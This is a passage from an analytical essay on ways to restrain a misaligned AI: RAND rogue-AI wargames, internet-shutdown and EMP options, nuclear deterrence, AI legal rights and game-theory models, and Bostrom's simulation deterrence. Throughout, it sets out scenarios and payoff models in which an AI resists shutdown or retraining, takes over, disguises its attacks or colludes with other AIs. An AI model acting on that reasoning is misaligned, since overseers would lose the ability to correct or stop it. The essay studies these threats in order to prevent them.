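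The participants could not choose a response without knowing whether China or a rogue AI was responsible, because the two cases called for responses they could hardly combine. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

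A week later in the game, the participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan for finding the infected systems and shutting them down, but said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out. They also wanted to know the AI's goals so they could try to communicate with it.

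RAND's researchers decided how far the fictional AI had spread, so the exercise doesn't measure how likely such a crisis is. But it shows that officials who are willing to respond may still respond to the wrong enemy. An AI that understood this could make its attacks appear to come from China. The participants found a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

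### Attacking an AI everywhere at once

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND study, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if officials knew that they faced an AI and that it had spread around the world. Vermeer examines three options that might reach the whole planet: nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and specialised AI that would attack the rogue one. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would do much less harm if officials knew where the AI was.

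A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, but it comes close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

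Even then, the pulse might not disable the AI's data centres. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, and losing it could deprive the AI of electricity. But people need electricity too, and an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before they did. The attack would look to other nuclear powers exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and they might retaliate. Vermeer thinks all the conditions for a successful attack are extremely unlikely to hold at once.

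An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Target | What the United States would have to control | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The system by which networks tell each other where to send traffic | Nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably foreign | Set up its own routes through smaller or private networks |
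| The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Cables and the buildings where networks connect | More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Use satellites and private connections |

The internet's domain name directory may be the easiest target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run it are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they shut it down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. But the directory exists mainly because people find names easier to use than numbers, and an AI could use the numbers directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping it.

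None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to find and remove it without the internet, while the shutdown interfered with payments, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces.

The last option is to use other AI systems against the rogue AI. One version, "digital vermin", would spread onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power on useless calculations. Another, a hunter-killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter would have a large advantage because a government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a hunter good enough to win might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and people might then lose control of both. The hunter would also have to refuse any deal the rogue AI offered.

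Vermeer considers AI tools somewhat more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. The study recommends that countries plan together before a crisis so that each could quickly shut down systems on its own territory. Its main recommendation is to prevent such a crisis.

Of the four conditions for an outside check, dependence is the one these options meet least well. The AI needs electricity, chips and connections, but people need most of them too, and may cope less well without them. An AI that knew this might doubt that any government would carry out the attack. In the inequality *p* × *c* > *b*, *p* could then be very small even if *c* were large.

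### When one company pulls far ahead

An AI could put itself beyond the reach of governments without escaping. In June 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described one way this could happen in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026). Cotra starts from the fact that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in capability for the previous couple of years. If one of their systems misbehaved, people could use another of similar ability to defend themselves.

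An intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, could make rivals' models useless against the leader's. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival. If AI makes research 20 times faster, that lead amounts to five years of progress at the usual pace. People might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

Cotra compares relying on AI for defence to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already need AI to find and repair the weaknesses that AI can exploit, and armies might eventually need it to defend against AI-run armies. If only one company could supply good enough AI, the police and the military would depend on a company they might one day have to restrain. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the American military. In either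 case, the AI might be perfectly obedient, and the danger would come from the people it obeyed.

If the AIs are misaligned, having several AI-run armies may not help. Cotra expects developers to train most of these AIs in broadly similar ways, which could easily give the AIs reasons to undermine human control. The AIs running the American and Chinese armies might then cooperate against both governments, as the two countries' AIs do in *AI 2027*.

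That outcome is far from certain, since similar training could also make both systems trustworthy if the shared methods were good. But the experiments on leniency and shared mistakes give some reason to think that two AIs from different companies are less independent than two human armies.

Governments could try to keep several companies evenly matched, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each company less time for safety, and that the balance would be hard to achieve. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would check that companies complied.

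The first rule would outlaw the gap between internal and public models that Axios reported in November. It could also force a company to either sell an unsafe model or give up studying it through everyday use. The second rule would reduce the danger from an ambitious chief executive, but it offers less protection against a misaligned AI, because misalignment means the training has not worked as intended. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks governments are more likely to take over AI companies, partly or completely. That would give officials more control over the developer but concentrate power in the executive branch.

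The government's independent capacity would probably disappear first. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The government is therefore poorly placed to build an equal system of its own. It could still send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity, but only until the company's AI was guarding the building and its power supply.

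### What other countries can withhold

Foreign governments have less legal power over an American company, but they control things it needs. More than 90% of the world's advanced chips are made outside the United States, particularly in Taiwan and South Korea, according to HSToday's *Semiconductors*. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in machines that print circuits onto chips. Chatham House cites it as an example of how a smaller country can gain influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Leicht suggests in *The Awareness Gap* that countries left behind by AI might restrict exports of such machines as a "desperation move", or slow the spread of AI through regulation.

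A Forethought essay explains how middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might use this leverage. The United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. They could supply it with chips and diplomatic support in return for access to the best American AI. If the United States refused, they could threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

American AI companies also want foreign customers, and much of AI's value depends on things such as factories, skilled workers and established suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. Forethought hopes that this could keep middle powers economically important, perhaps indefinitely. As a further guarantee, these countries could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States later cut off their access.

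These forms of leverage would take effect at different speeds, and automation would end them at different times.

| What other countries control | How soon withholding it would hurt | What would end the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | Slowly, because existing chips keep running | Chip factories under the AI's control |
| Customers | As income from abroad fell | An economy that no longer needed that income |
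| Factories, workers and know-how | When the AI needed to make physical goods | Enough robots and automated factories at home |
| Kill switches on data centres | At once | Copies elsewhere, or a way to disable the switches |

Forethought imagines that the United States might eventually produce 99% of the world's output. Losing every foreign customer would then cost it very little. Chips could remain a bottleneck for longer, but an embargo that took two years to hurt would be too slow to stop an intelligence explosion that lasted six months.

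A state can also lose its leverage by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers (Bennett School, 2026). A country that threatened a superintelligence with an embargo would give it a reason to develop its own supplies too, and the superintelligence might do so much faster than South Korea did.

Forethought therefore wants middle powers to use their leverage before superintelligence arrives. They would insist that the United States design it to permanently refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States might give up little by agreeing, since it could still become very rich and secure. To be reliable, the safeguard would have to survive every attempt by a later American government to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres. Forethought admits that this would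 hand an extraordinary amount of power to an AI, and that outsiders would find the arrangement very hard to verify.

All of this assumes that middle powers are bargaining with people in Washington. With a misaligned AI, the promise would be worth little, since nobody could be sure that the AI shared the goals its makers had tried to give it. The threat to help China would also fail if the American and Chinese AIs had made a deal. Physical leverage would be more reliable, because an AI that needs chips needs them whatever its goals are. Middle powers could therefore hinder such an AI for a while. Whether they would is more doubtful, since each would lose money and American protection by acting, and could hope that another would act first.

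### Nuclear weapons

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two specialists in AI and national security, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nuclear weapons protect North Korea even though the United States and South Korea together have about a thousandfold economic advantage over it. To take away a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second strike), an attacker would have to destroy all of its nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems for ordering their launch, or shoot down the missiles.

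Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that each of these would remain very hard even with advanced AI. Nuclear submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and a single one that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders can also use cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads. Cutting leaders off from their forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. An attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation.

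*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) replies that these obstacles are mostly a matter of cost. AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and a country with a large lead in AI could then afford vast networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, stopping them would be cheaper.

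However, the example works only if the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender could add cheap decoys. Pimpale's case is stronger if several improvements happen together, because interceptors would have to stop only the missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate weapons could also be much smaller, which could cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to use them.

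Both sides agree that speed matters. Winter-Levy said that if AI improved faster than a nuclear state could adapt, the state's forces could be vulnerable for periods. The state might not notice, because an enemy could gain the advantage just by better analysing intelligence it already had. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give states more time. China could use that time to strengthen its forces with its own AI, while Russia, which has almost no ability to compete in AI, would probably fall further behind.

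This debate is mostly about governments that use AI against one another. A threat to destroy their cities restrains them because they care about those cities. A misaligned AI might need cities only for their workers, power stations and factories. One commenter on "Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike" argues that an AI could accept losing 99% of its side if its enemy lost everything, because it could restore itself from backups and rebuild. If the surviving 1% of its factories doubled in number every year, it would have as many as before in less than seven years.

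To rebuild, though, the surviving 1% would have to include everything needed to make chips, energy and robots. Today no small part of the world has all of that. An AI that survived a nuclear war on a few servers might stop when the electricity failed or the chips wore out. Nuclear weapons would therefore threaten it most while it still relied on a fragile worldwide economy, which is also when embargoes and power cuts would hurt it.

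The threat would be much harder for people to carry out. An AI's data centres and power stations are in particular countries, near people's homes. A government might have to bomb its own citizens, or attack another nuclear power and risk retaliation, so the AI could reasonably expect it to hesitate. If the AI put the chance of an attack at 5%, the threat would deter it only if the attack would do more than 20 times as much damage as the AI expected to gain.

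Nuclear weapons could even protect the AI, because a nuclear-armed government that sheltered it could deter other countries from attacking its data centres. The AI might also persuade officials not to use nuclear weapons against it, or gain access to the systems that control those weapons. Neither approach would require it to locate nuclear-armed submarines.

Even a credible nuclear threat would deter the AI only if holding back left it better off. If people intended to delete it as soon as they safely could, it would expect destruction either way and have little reason to hold back. Its opponents would have to promise that it could survive if it left them alone, and it would have to believe them.

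## Shared law and reciprocal rights between people and AI systems

Under present law, an AI is property that its developer may delete or retrain at any time, so it would have little reason to believe a promise that people will let it survive. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that changing this would make people safer. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is one of the philosophers who posed the polarity problem. They would give capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, as companies already can. An AI with these rights could earn what it wanted from people instead of fighting them for it.

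The proposal applies to AIs of roughly human ability, within wide margins. Salib and Goldstein assume that such an AI is at least partly misaligned, can anticipate what people will do, and might win or lose a war with them.

### Why each side would attack

In their model, people and AIs are two players, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently removing people's power to do these things. The payoffs are made up, and only their order matters.

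| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with legal penalties does not help, because it already expects people to delete it.

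A modest reform would give an AI the right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed, but still let its owner decide what it works on. In the model, people who exploit an AI under this rule get 3,500 and leave it 1,500. The AI obeys, because attacking would bring it only 1,000. But this peace is fragile, because if people got less than 3,000 from exploiting the AI, they would do better to leave it alone, and it would then attack. Since the AI needs more than 1,000, there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would keep the peace. People also lose something whenever the AI gains, so it has reason to expect them to revoke the right.

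### How trade changes the choice

People and AI systems both gain from trade. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Without a court, a buyer in the model gets 5 by taking the goods and giving nothing in return, but only 3 by keeping the bargain, so a sensible seller won't deliver. A court that penalizes cheating reduces the cheat's gain to 2, and both sides then do best by keeping their word and earning 3 each. A contract not to start a war would be worthless because nobody would be left to sue the winner.

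A payoff of 3 is much smaller than 5,000, but people and AIs can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. The future trade an AI would lose by attacking is part of *c* in the inequality *p* × *c* > *b*. Unlike an embargo or sabotage, this loss does not depend on anyone's willingness to impose it, because the AI cannot trade with partners it has destroyed.

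The figure of 1,667 exchanges gives distant payoffs the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges, but that is true only for a patient AI. With a discount factor of δ per exchange, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, endless trade is worth only 300. With one exchange a day, the threshold of 0.9994 equals an annual discount factor of about 0.80, which many AIs might meet. Very few would meet it with one exchange a year, because their annual factor would have to be at least 0.9994. As in Thompson's model, the result depends on how quickly trade yields its payoffs compared with theft.

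Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, as Salib and Goldstein accept. An AI that is sure people will attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. The more trade is worth to the AI, the more likely an attack has to seem before the AI does better by attacking. If trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should keep trading unless it puts the chance of an attack above about 83%. If trade is worth 5,100, a 10% chance is enough to make it attack.

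Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show what people intend. People would have to give something up to share the value of a weak AI's work, which makes the gesture more believable than words. But Salib and Goldstein also expect that people would unite to override the rights if AIs did something very frightening. That may reassure voters, but it should worry an AI that could lose its rights because of what another AI did.

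As in Thompson's model, trade protects people only while they have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think this could depend on what AIs run short of. An AI short of chips could hire people to maintain its servers, but an AI short of energy would compete with its own workers for it and might prefer to "let humans starve in the dark."

Some evidence suggests that trade makes groups less violent towards each other. Salib and Goldstein cite research by the economist Saumitra Jha showing less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both studies, though, neither group could have replaced the other with machines.

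### Why people and AIs might fight anyway

Most conflicts end in a deal, because war destroys part of what both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard bargaining model to ask when the two sides fail to reach one. Suppose two sides are dividing some resources, a war would destroy 20% of them, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting (0.5 × 0.8), so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

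Hidden information can make such a deal impossible. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of what is at stake from a war, and together they demand 112%. People and AIs are unusually likely to disagree about their chances because they have never fought each other, tests of an AI's abilities reveal little about how it would do in a war, and some leaders may not believe that an AI can be an opponent at all. Each side also has a reason to bluff.

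Even if both sides agree on the odds, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose they are dividing ten years of output, and a war would destroy 20% of each year's. People have a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance from next year on. If they fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6 years' worth of output. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 64% of everything from next year. Even if it gave them all of this year's output, they would get at most

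1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24

years' worth. Both sides would be better off if the AI promised people 60% every year, but next year it would have no reason to keep that promise.

AI makes this problem worse because its abilities can jump suddenly, especially if AIs improve themselves. When power shifts gradually, the two sides have more chance to adjust their bargain. Some bargains also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let an AI improve itself.

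Wars between states often have limits, partly because both sides have cities and civilians to lose. An AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of AI computers. Either measure might limit a war, though an AI with its own territory could become harder to stop.

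Goldstein would also cap the growth of AI abilities and measure them better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which reveal what happens inside a model, as one possible way to make an AI's commitments verifiable. Such tools might help people trust an AI, but the AI would still have to trust parliaments not to change the law after an election.

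A commenter on the LessWrong summary of Goldstein's paper objects that learning to negotiate with humans would solve only a small part of ants' survival problem. Goldstein agrees that the model does not apply to such unequal opponents. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect to get about 98% of them by fighting, so people could get just under 2% at most from a deal.

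### When an AI gains by taking over

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares two choices for a misaligned AI that people might shut down. If it cooperates, it earns *r* in each period until people shut it down, which they do with probability *h* per period. If it takes over, it pays a one-time cost *C*, earns nothing else in that period, and then earns *r* forever. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating is worth

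*r* / (1 − δ(1 − *h*))

and taking over is worth

δ*r* / (1 − δ) − *C*.

If δ is 0.99 and *h* is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and taking over is worth 99*r* minus the cost, so the AI gains by taking over unless the cost exceeds about 49 periods' income. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth about 9.2*r* and taking over at most 9*r*, so the AI cooperates even if a takeover would cost nothing. Patience therefore gives the AI more reason to take over in Saklakov's model, because it values the years it would lose to a shutdown, but less reason to attack in Salib and Goldstein's, because it values the trade it would lose.

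Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. An AI that might fail would be more cautious. The table shows how sure of success it would have to be before trying, if δ is 0.99, the attempt has no other downside, and failure leaves it with nothing.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Chance of success that would justify a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 50*r* | above 51% |
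| 0.1% | about 91*r* | above 92% |
| None | 100*r* | none is high enough |

A reliable legal right to continue running could therefore restrain an AI even without trade, though trade would also help. If the risk of shutdown were 1%, trade would have to nearly double the AI's income to make cooperation as good as a takeover that was certain to succeed and lost the AI nothing. If the risk were 0.1%, trade would have to increase its income by only about 9%. But developers routinely retire old models, so lowering the risk to 0.1% would require a big change in how they work.

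Saklakov also finds that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by confronting people, because people who understand this will shut it down first. An AI that expected a shutdown would have even more reason to act first. People can escape this spiral by ensuring that the AI would lose a lot from a takeover, or by building an AI that would count harm to people as a loss.

### Law among AIs

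Most of this reasoning assumes that people can still punish an AI or offer it something. An older argument by the economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, explains why AIs might respect people's rights even when people can do neither. He compares living among vastly superior robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell and can't choose their new neighbours' values. They mainly need the neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thinks that if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people, people could live comfortably on their savings in an extremely rich world.

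AIs with different goals would have their own reasons to want a law they shared with people, because they would make agreements, own property and need protection from theft. If one AI robbed people, the others might see it as a threat to their own property, so each might hesitate to break a law that also protected it.

One of Hanson's readers asks why engineers who could make robots value the law would not give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that an AI that wanted people to get what they want would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Hanson's approach is most useful if engineers can't build such an AI. Some legal scholars would make obedience to the law part of alignment, and Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, defends a "law-first" approach. But AIs might one day write the law,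 and an AI that reliably obeyed it would protect people only as long as the law did.

### A law that leaves people out

European empires often respected one another's claims while denying those of the people they colonized. No African ruler was represented at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where the powers agreed that a government taking a new stretch of African coast would notify the others so they could press any claims of their own. European agents signed treaties with African rulers, but often used the treaties mainly to prove their claims to other Europeans.

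American law drew a similar line. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that discovery gave a European nation rights against other European nations, and refused to recognise land titles that private buyers had obtained directly from Native Americans. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), it held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government still removed most of the Cherokee by force in 1838. White landowners had little reason to fear that they would be next, because the distinction between them and Native Americans was clear.

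AIs could draw such a line between themselves and people. Because the line would be easy to see, they could take people's property without making one another feel less secure. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might want a law that protected the weak, but a law that protected only outdated AIs would be enough.

Hanson's best answer is to make it hard to separate people from AIs. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that they use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace. If AIs lent money to people, owned shares in people's companies and relied on the same courts, a law that cancelled people's property rights would also make many AIs poorer.

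The Portuguese Inquisition is a useful test of this answer. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on how inquisitors targeted merchants of Jewish descent and seized all their assets. Foreigners who had lent these merchants money could not get it back, and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Breaking the rules to take one group's property did frighten others, as Hanson's argument would suggest. But the Inquisition continued, keeping what it seized while others bore much of the loss.

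Shared institutions would protect people better if someone powerful were willing to defend them. In the fictional treaties between AIs, people did best when an aligned AI was strong enough to bargain for them. A single dominant AI would have no equals to share a law with, and another of Hanson's readers argues that the law must therefore include effective ways to prevent centralized power.

Excluded people have sometimes changed the law later. For example, former colonies could help pass Resolution 1514 because they had become states with seats in the UN General Assembly. If AIs controlled the economy and the armed forces, people might never regain the power to change the rules.

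### Accommodating an AI's needs

The historian Dagomar Degroot reverses the colonial comparison, casting people as the empire. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) sees "disturbing echoes" of imperialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines. Degroot argues that humanity should align itself with machines' needs as well as aligning machines with its own, even if machines can never truly think like people. Alignment would then help machines understand what, or perhaps who, they are instead of enslaving them. Degroot thinks this could give people a bright future on a planet they share with more capable minds.

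Salib and Goldstein reach a partly similar conclusion without taking a position on whether AIs have minds. They expect scientists and philosophers to keep disagreeing about consciousness, and they think people will rarely grant rights that burden them out of kindness, as factory farming shows. An AI with money could buy what it needed, so nobody would have to guess what was good for it.

Kindness might make people safer, though this is less certain. An AI could learn from people how to treat weaker minds, much as the models trained on stories of aligned AI made better choices. But an AI that did not care about its treatment could accept the benefits and later turn on people. More power also makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so some of an AI's needs would conflict with human safety. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves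 freely or keep their activities private.

### Whether rights would make AIs too powerful

Even limited rights would let an AI become rich, and it could spend its money on computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously but think rights would reduce the overall risk. Rights would make little difference to a weak AI, and people could not survive an attack by an extremely strong one with or without them. For an AI in between, war is almost certain in their model without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

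That conclusion depends heavily on how likely the war is. Suppose people would have a 60% chance of winning a war now. If war is certain unless the AI gets rights, granting them makes people safer as long as there is less than a 40% chance that the AI will use the extra time to become unbeatable and then attack. If the chance of war without rights is only 50%, people have an 80% chance of avoiding defeat without granting them, and that limit falls to 20%.

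Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to increase their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules or ban it from certain markets. The fines would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Rights make AIs easier to regulate in this respect, because an AI with no property or contracts has nothing to lose from fines or market bans. But the courts would need to detect violations, and their penalties would work only while people could still enforce them.

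Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. Even a moderate chance of losing future chips would make an attack less attractive, so the system would not have to work every time. Many people could get by with ordinary computers. But an AI that already had its own chip factories might be able to protect them.

Legal rights for AIs could also make it harder to hold people responsible for the harm their AIs cause. Salib and Goldstein compare the rights they propose to those of companies, and a company can shield its owners from liability for harm the company causes. A developer could similarly leave its most dangerous work to a legally independent AI with little money, and people injured by that work might win in court but collect nothing. Lawmakers could keep developers liable for the AIs they create, but a developer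 that had to pay for an AI's mistakes would want the power to shut it down, which is one of the powers that gave the AI a reason to attack.

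## Bostrom's argument that an AI should respect norms of unseen powers

Fines, embargoes and shutdowns restrain an AI only while somebody on Earth can impose them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that even an AI with no opponents left might have reason to behave well, because there could be much more powerful beings elsewhere that care what it does and that it can neither see nor defeat.

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) is a draft, mostly in outline. He advises people, who he thinks have reason to build a superintelligence that becomes "a good cosmic citizen". But some of his reasons appeal only to self-interest, so they could also influence an AI that ended up with the wrong goals.

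### Who might be watching

Bostrom's "cosmic host" is the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could be a god, a group of civilisations that span galaxies, other superintelligences, or someone running our world as a computer simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because one could exist in several independent ways. An infinite universe, for example, should contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if none is close enough for us to observe.

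Simulators would have the most direct power over an AI, because they could switch it off. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors, nearly all the survivors choose not to, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. He estimates that simulating every human brain in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. At 10⁵⁴ operations per second, the long-run figure Restrepo cites for the world's computers, that would take far less than a trillionth of a second. A simulation good enough to fool an AI would need to include much more than brains, but computing power might not be the main obstacle.

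Other members of the host may be too far away ever to reach Earth. Bostrom suggests that they could still have influence by basing what they do at home on predictions of what others do elsewhere. Suppose an AI on Earth wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. A distant civilisation could predict how such an AI would treat its makers, and produce some paperclips only if it predicted that the AI would treat them well. The AI would never see those paperclips, but if it could work out the civilisation's policy, it would have a reason to treat its makers well. Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal trade, because neither side physically affects the other.

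### Why strangers might share norms

A host with many members could have norms only if its members agreed to some extent. Bostrom thinks advanced civilisations might grow alike, perhaps because societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign their own minds tend towards similar values. He notes that nearly all alignment failures could even produce AIs with the same wrong goal. Civilisations that stayed different might still settle on common rules, by meeting or by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies can want such rules. For example, two countries at war may both wish that someone stronger would make them stop fighting.

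*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, doubts that many civilisations would get this far. Messages between stars take so long that negotiation would be very difficult. Some civilisations might hide for fear of attack, and others might sleep for billions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient. The critique also lists the assumptions Bostrom's argument needs, including that the host's members are rational, can coordinate and have stable preferences that an AI could discover. If five such assumptions each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

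The critique also distinguishes norms from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. By that definition, a simulator who deleted disobedient AIs would be dominating them. An AI that obeyed only to avoid deletion would have no reason to continue once it was sure that nobody was watching.

### Moral and prudential reasons

Bostrom gives several moral reasons for respecting the host's norms. Someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who want the window open may have a duty to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. The host might also know more about morality than we do, since it would know more about almost everything else. Bostrom also considers whether the host's norms might be part of what morality is.

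A misaligned AI could understand Bostrom's argument and not care. Bostrom accepts that when the reasons for complying are moral, compliance may depend on a superintelligence having moral motives of its own. Training on human writing might supply some, but early tests in the LessWrong critique suggest that current models do not easily adopt a cosmic point of view. Tendencies differed between model families, and the models kept returning to human concerns even when researchers gave them principles meant to broaden their outlook.

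The prudential reasons are more promising, since an AI with almost any goal has something to lose. A simulator would easily meet three of the four conditions for an outside check, because it could do anything to the AI, the AI would depend on it completely, and it could act at any time. The fourth condition, its willingness to act, is in doubt. The AI would have to estimate that willingness without ever having met the simulator, whereas AIs that keep a common law because it protects their own property can observe one another.

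### A test that might be real life

In 2007 the blogger Rolf Nelson suggested that people could create this kind of doubt on purpose. His posts, which include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), describe two engineers, Alice and Bob, who each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would accidentally build an AI that cared only about its own reward. Nobody can tell which of them would succeed, so a coin toss decides who gets the job.

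1. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will also build the AI that Bob would have built. It will show this AI exactly what it would have observed if Bob had won.
2. If the AI in the test takes over but gives people reasonable freedom, it keeps its reward. If it doesn't, Alice's AI shuts it off.
3. If Bob wins, his AI sees the same things as the AI in the test would have seen, so it can't tell which of the two it is.

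In Nelson's figures, Bob's AI gets 1 by taking over without regard for people and 0.999 by taking over and sparing them. Let *q* be the chance that it is in a test. Sparing people is worth 0.999 in either case. Disregarding them is worth 1 in the real world and nothing in a test, or 1 − *q* on average. The AI therefore does better by sparing people if

0.999 > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 0.001.

Disregarding people would gain the AI only 0.1%, but it would lose everything it has if it were being tested. If the chance of a test is 1%, disregarding people has an expected value of only 0.99. Even a small chance of a test (*p*) is enough to satisfy the inequality *p* × *c* > *b*, because the possible loss (*c*) is so much larger than the gain (*b*).

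The philosopher Adam Elga described a human version in 2004. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. He can't be sure that he isn't the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not have given in. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson also observed that people never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that other intelligent beings might not either.

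### Paying the AI in the real world

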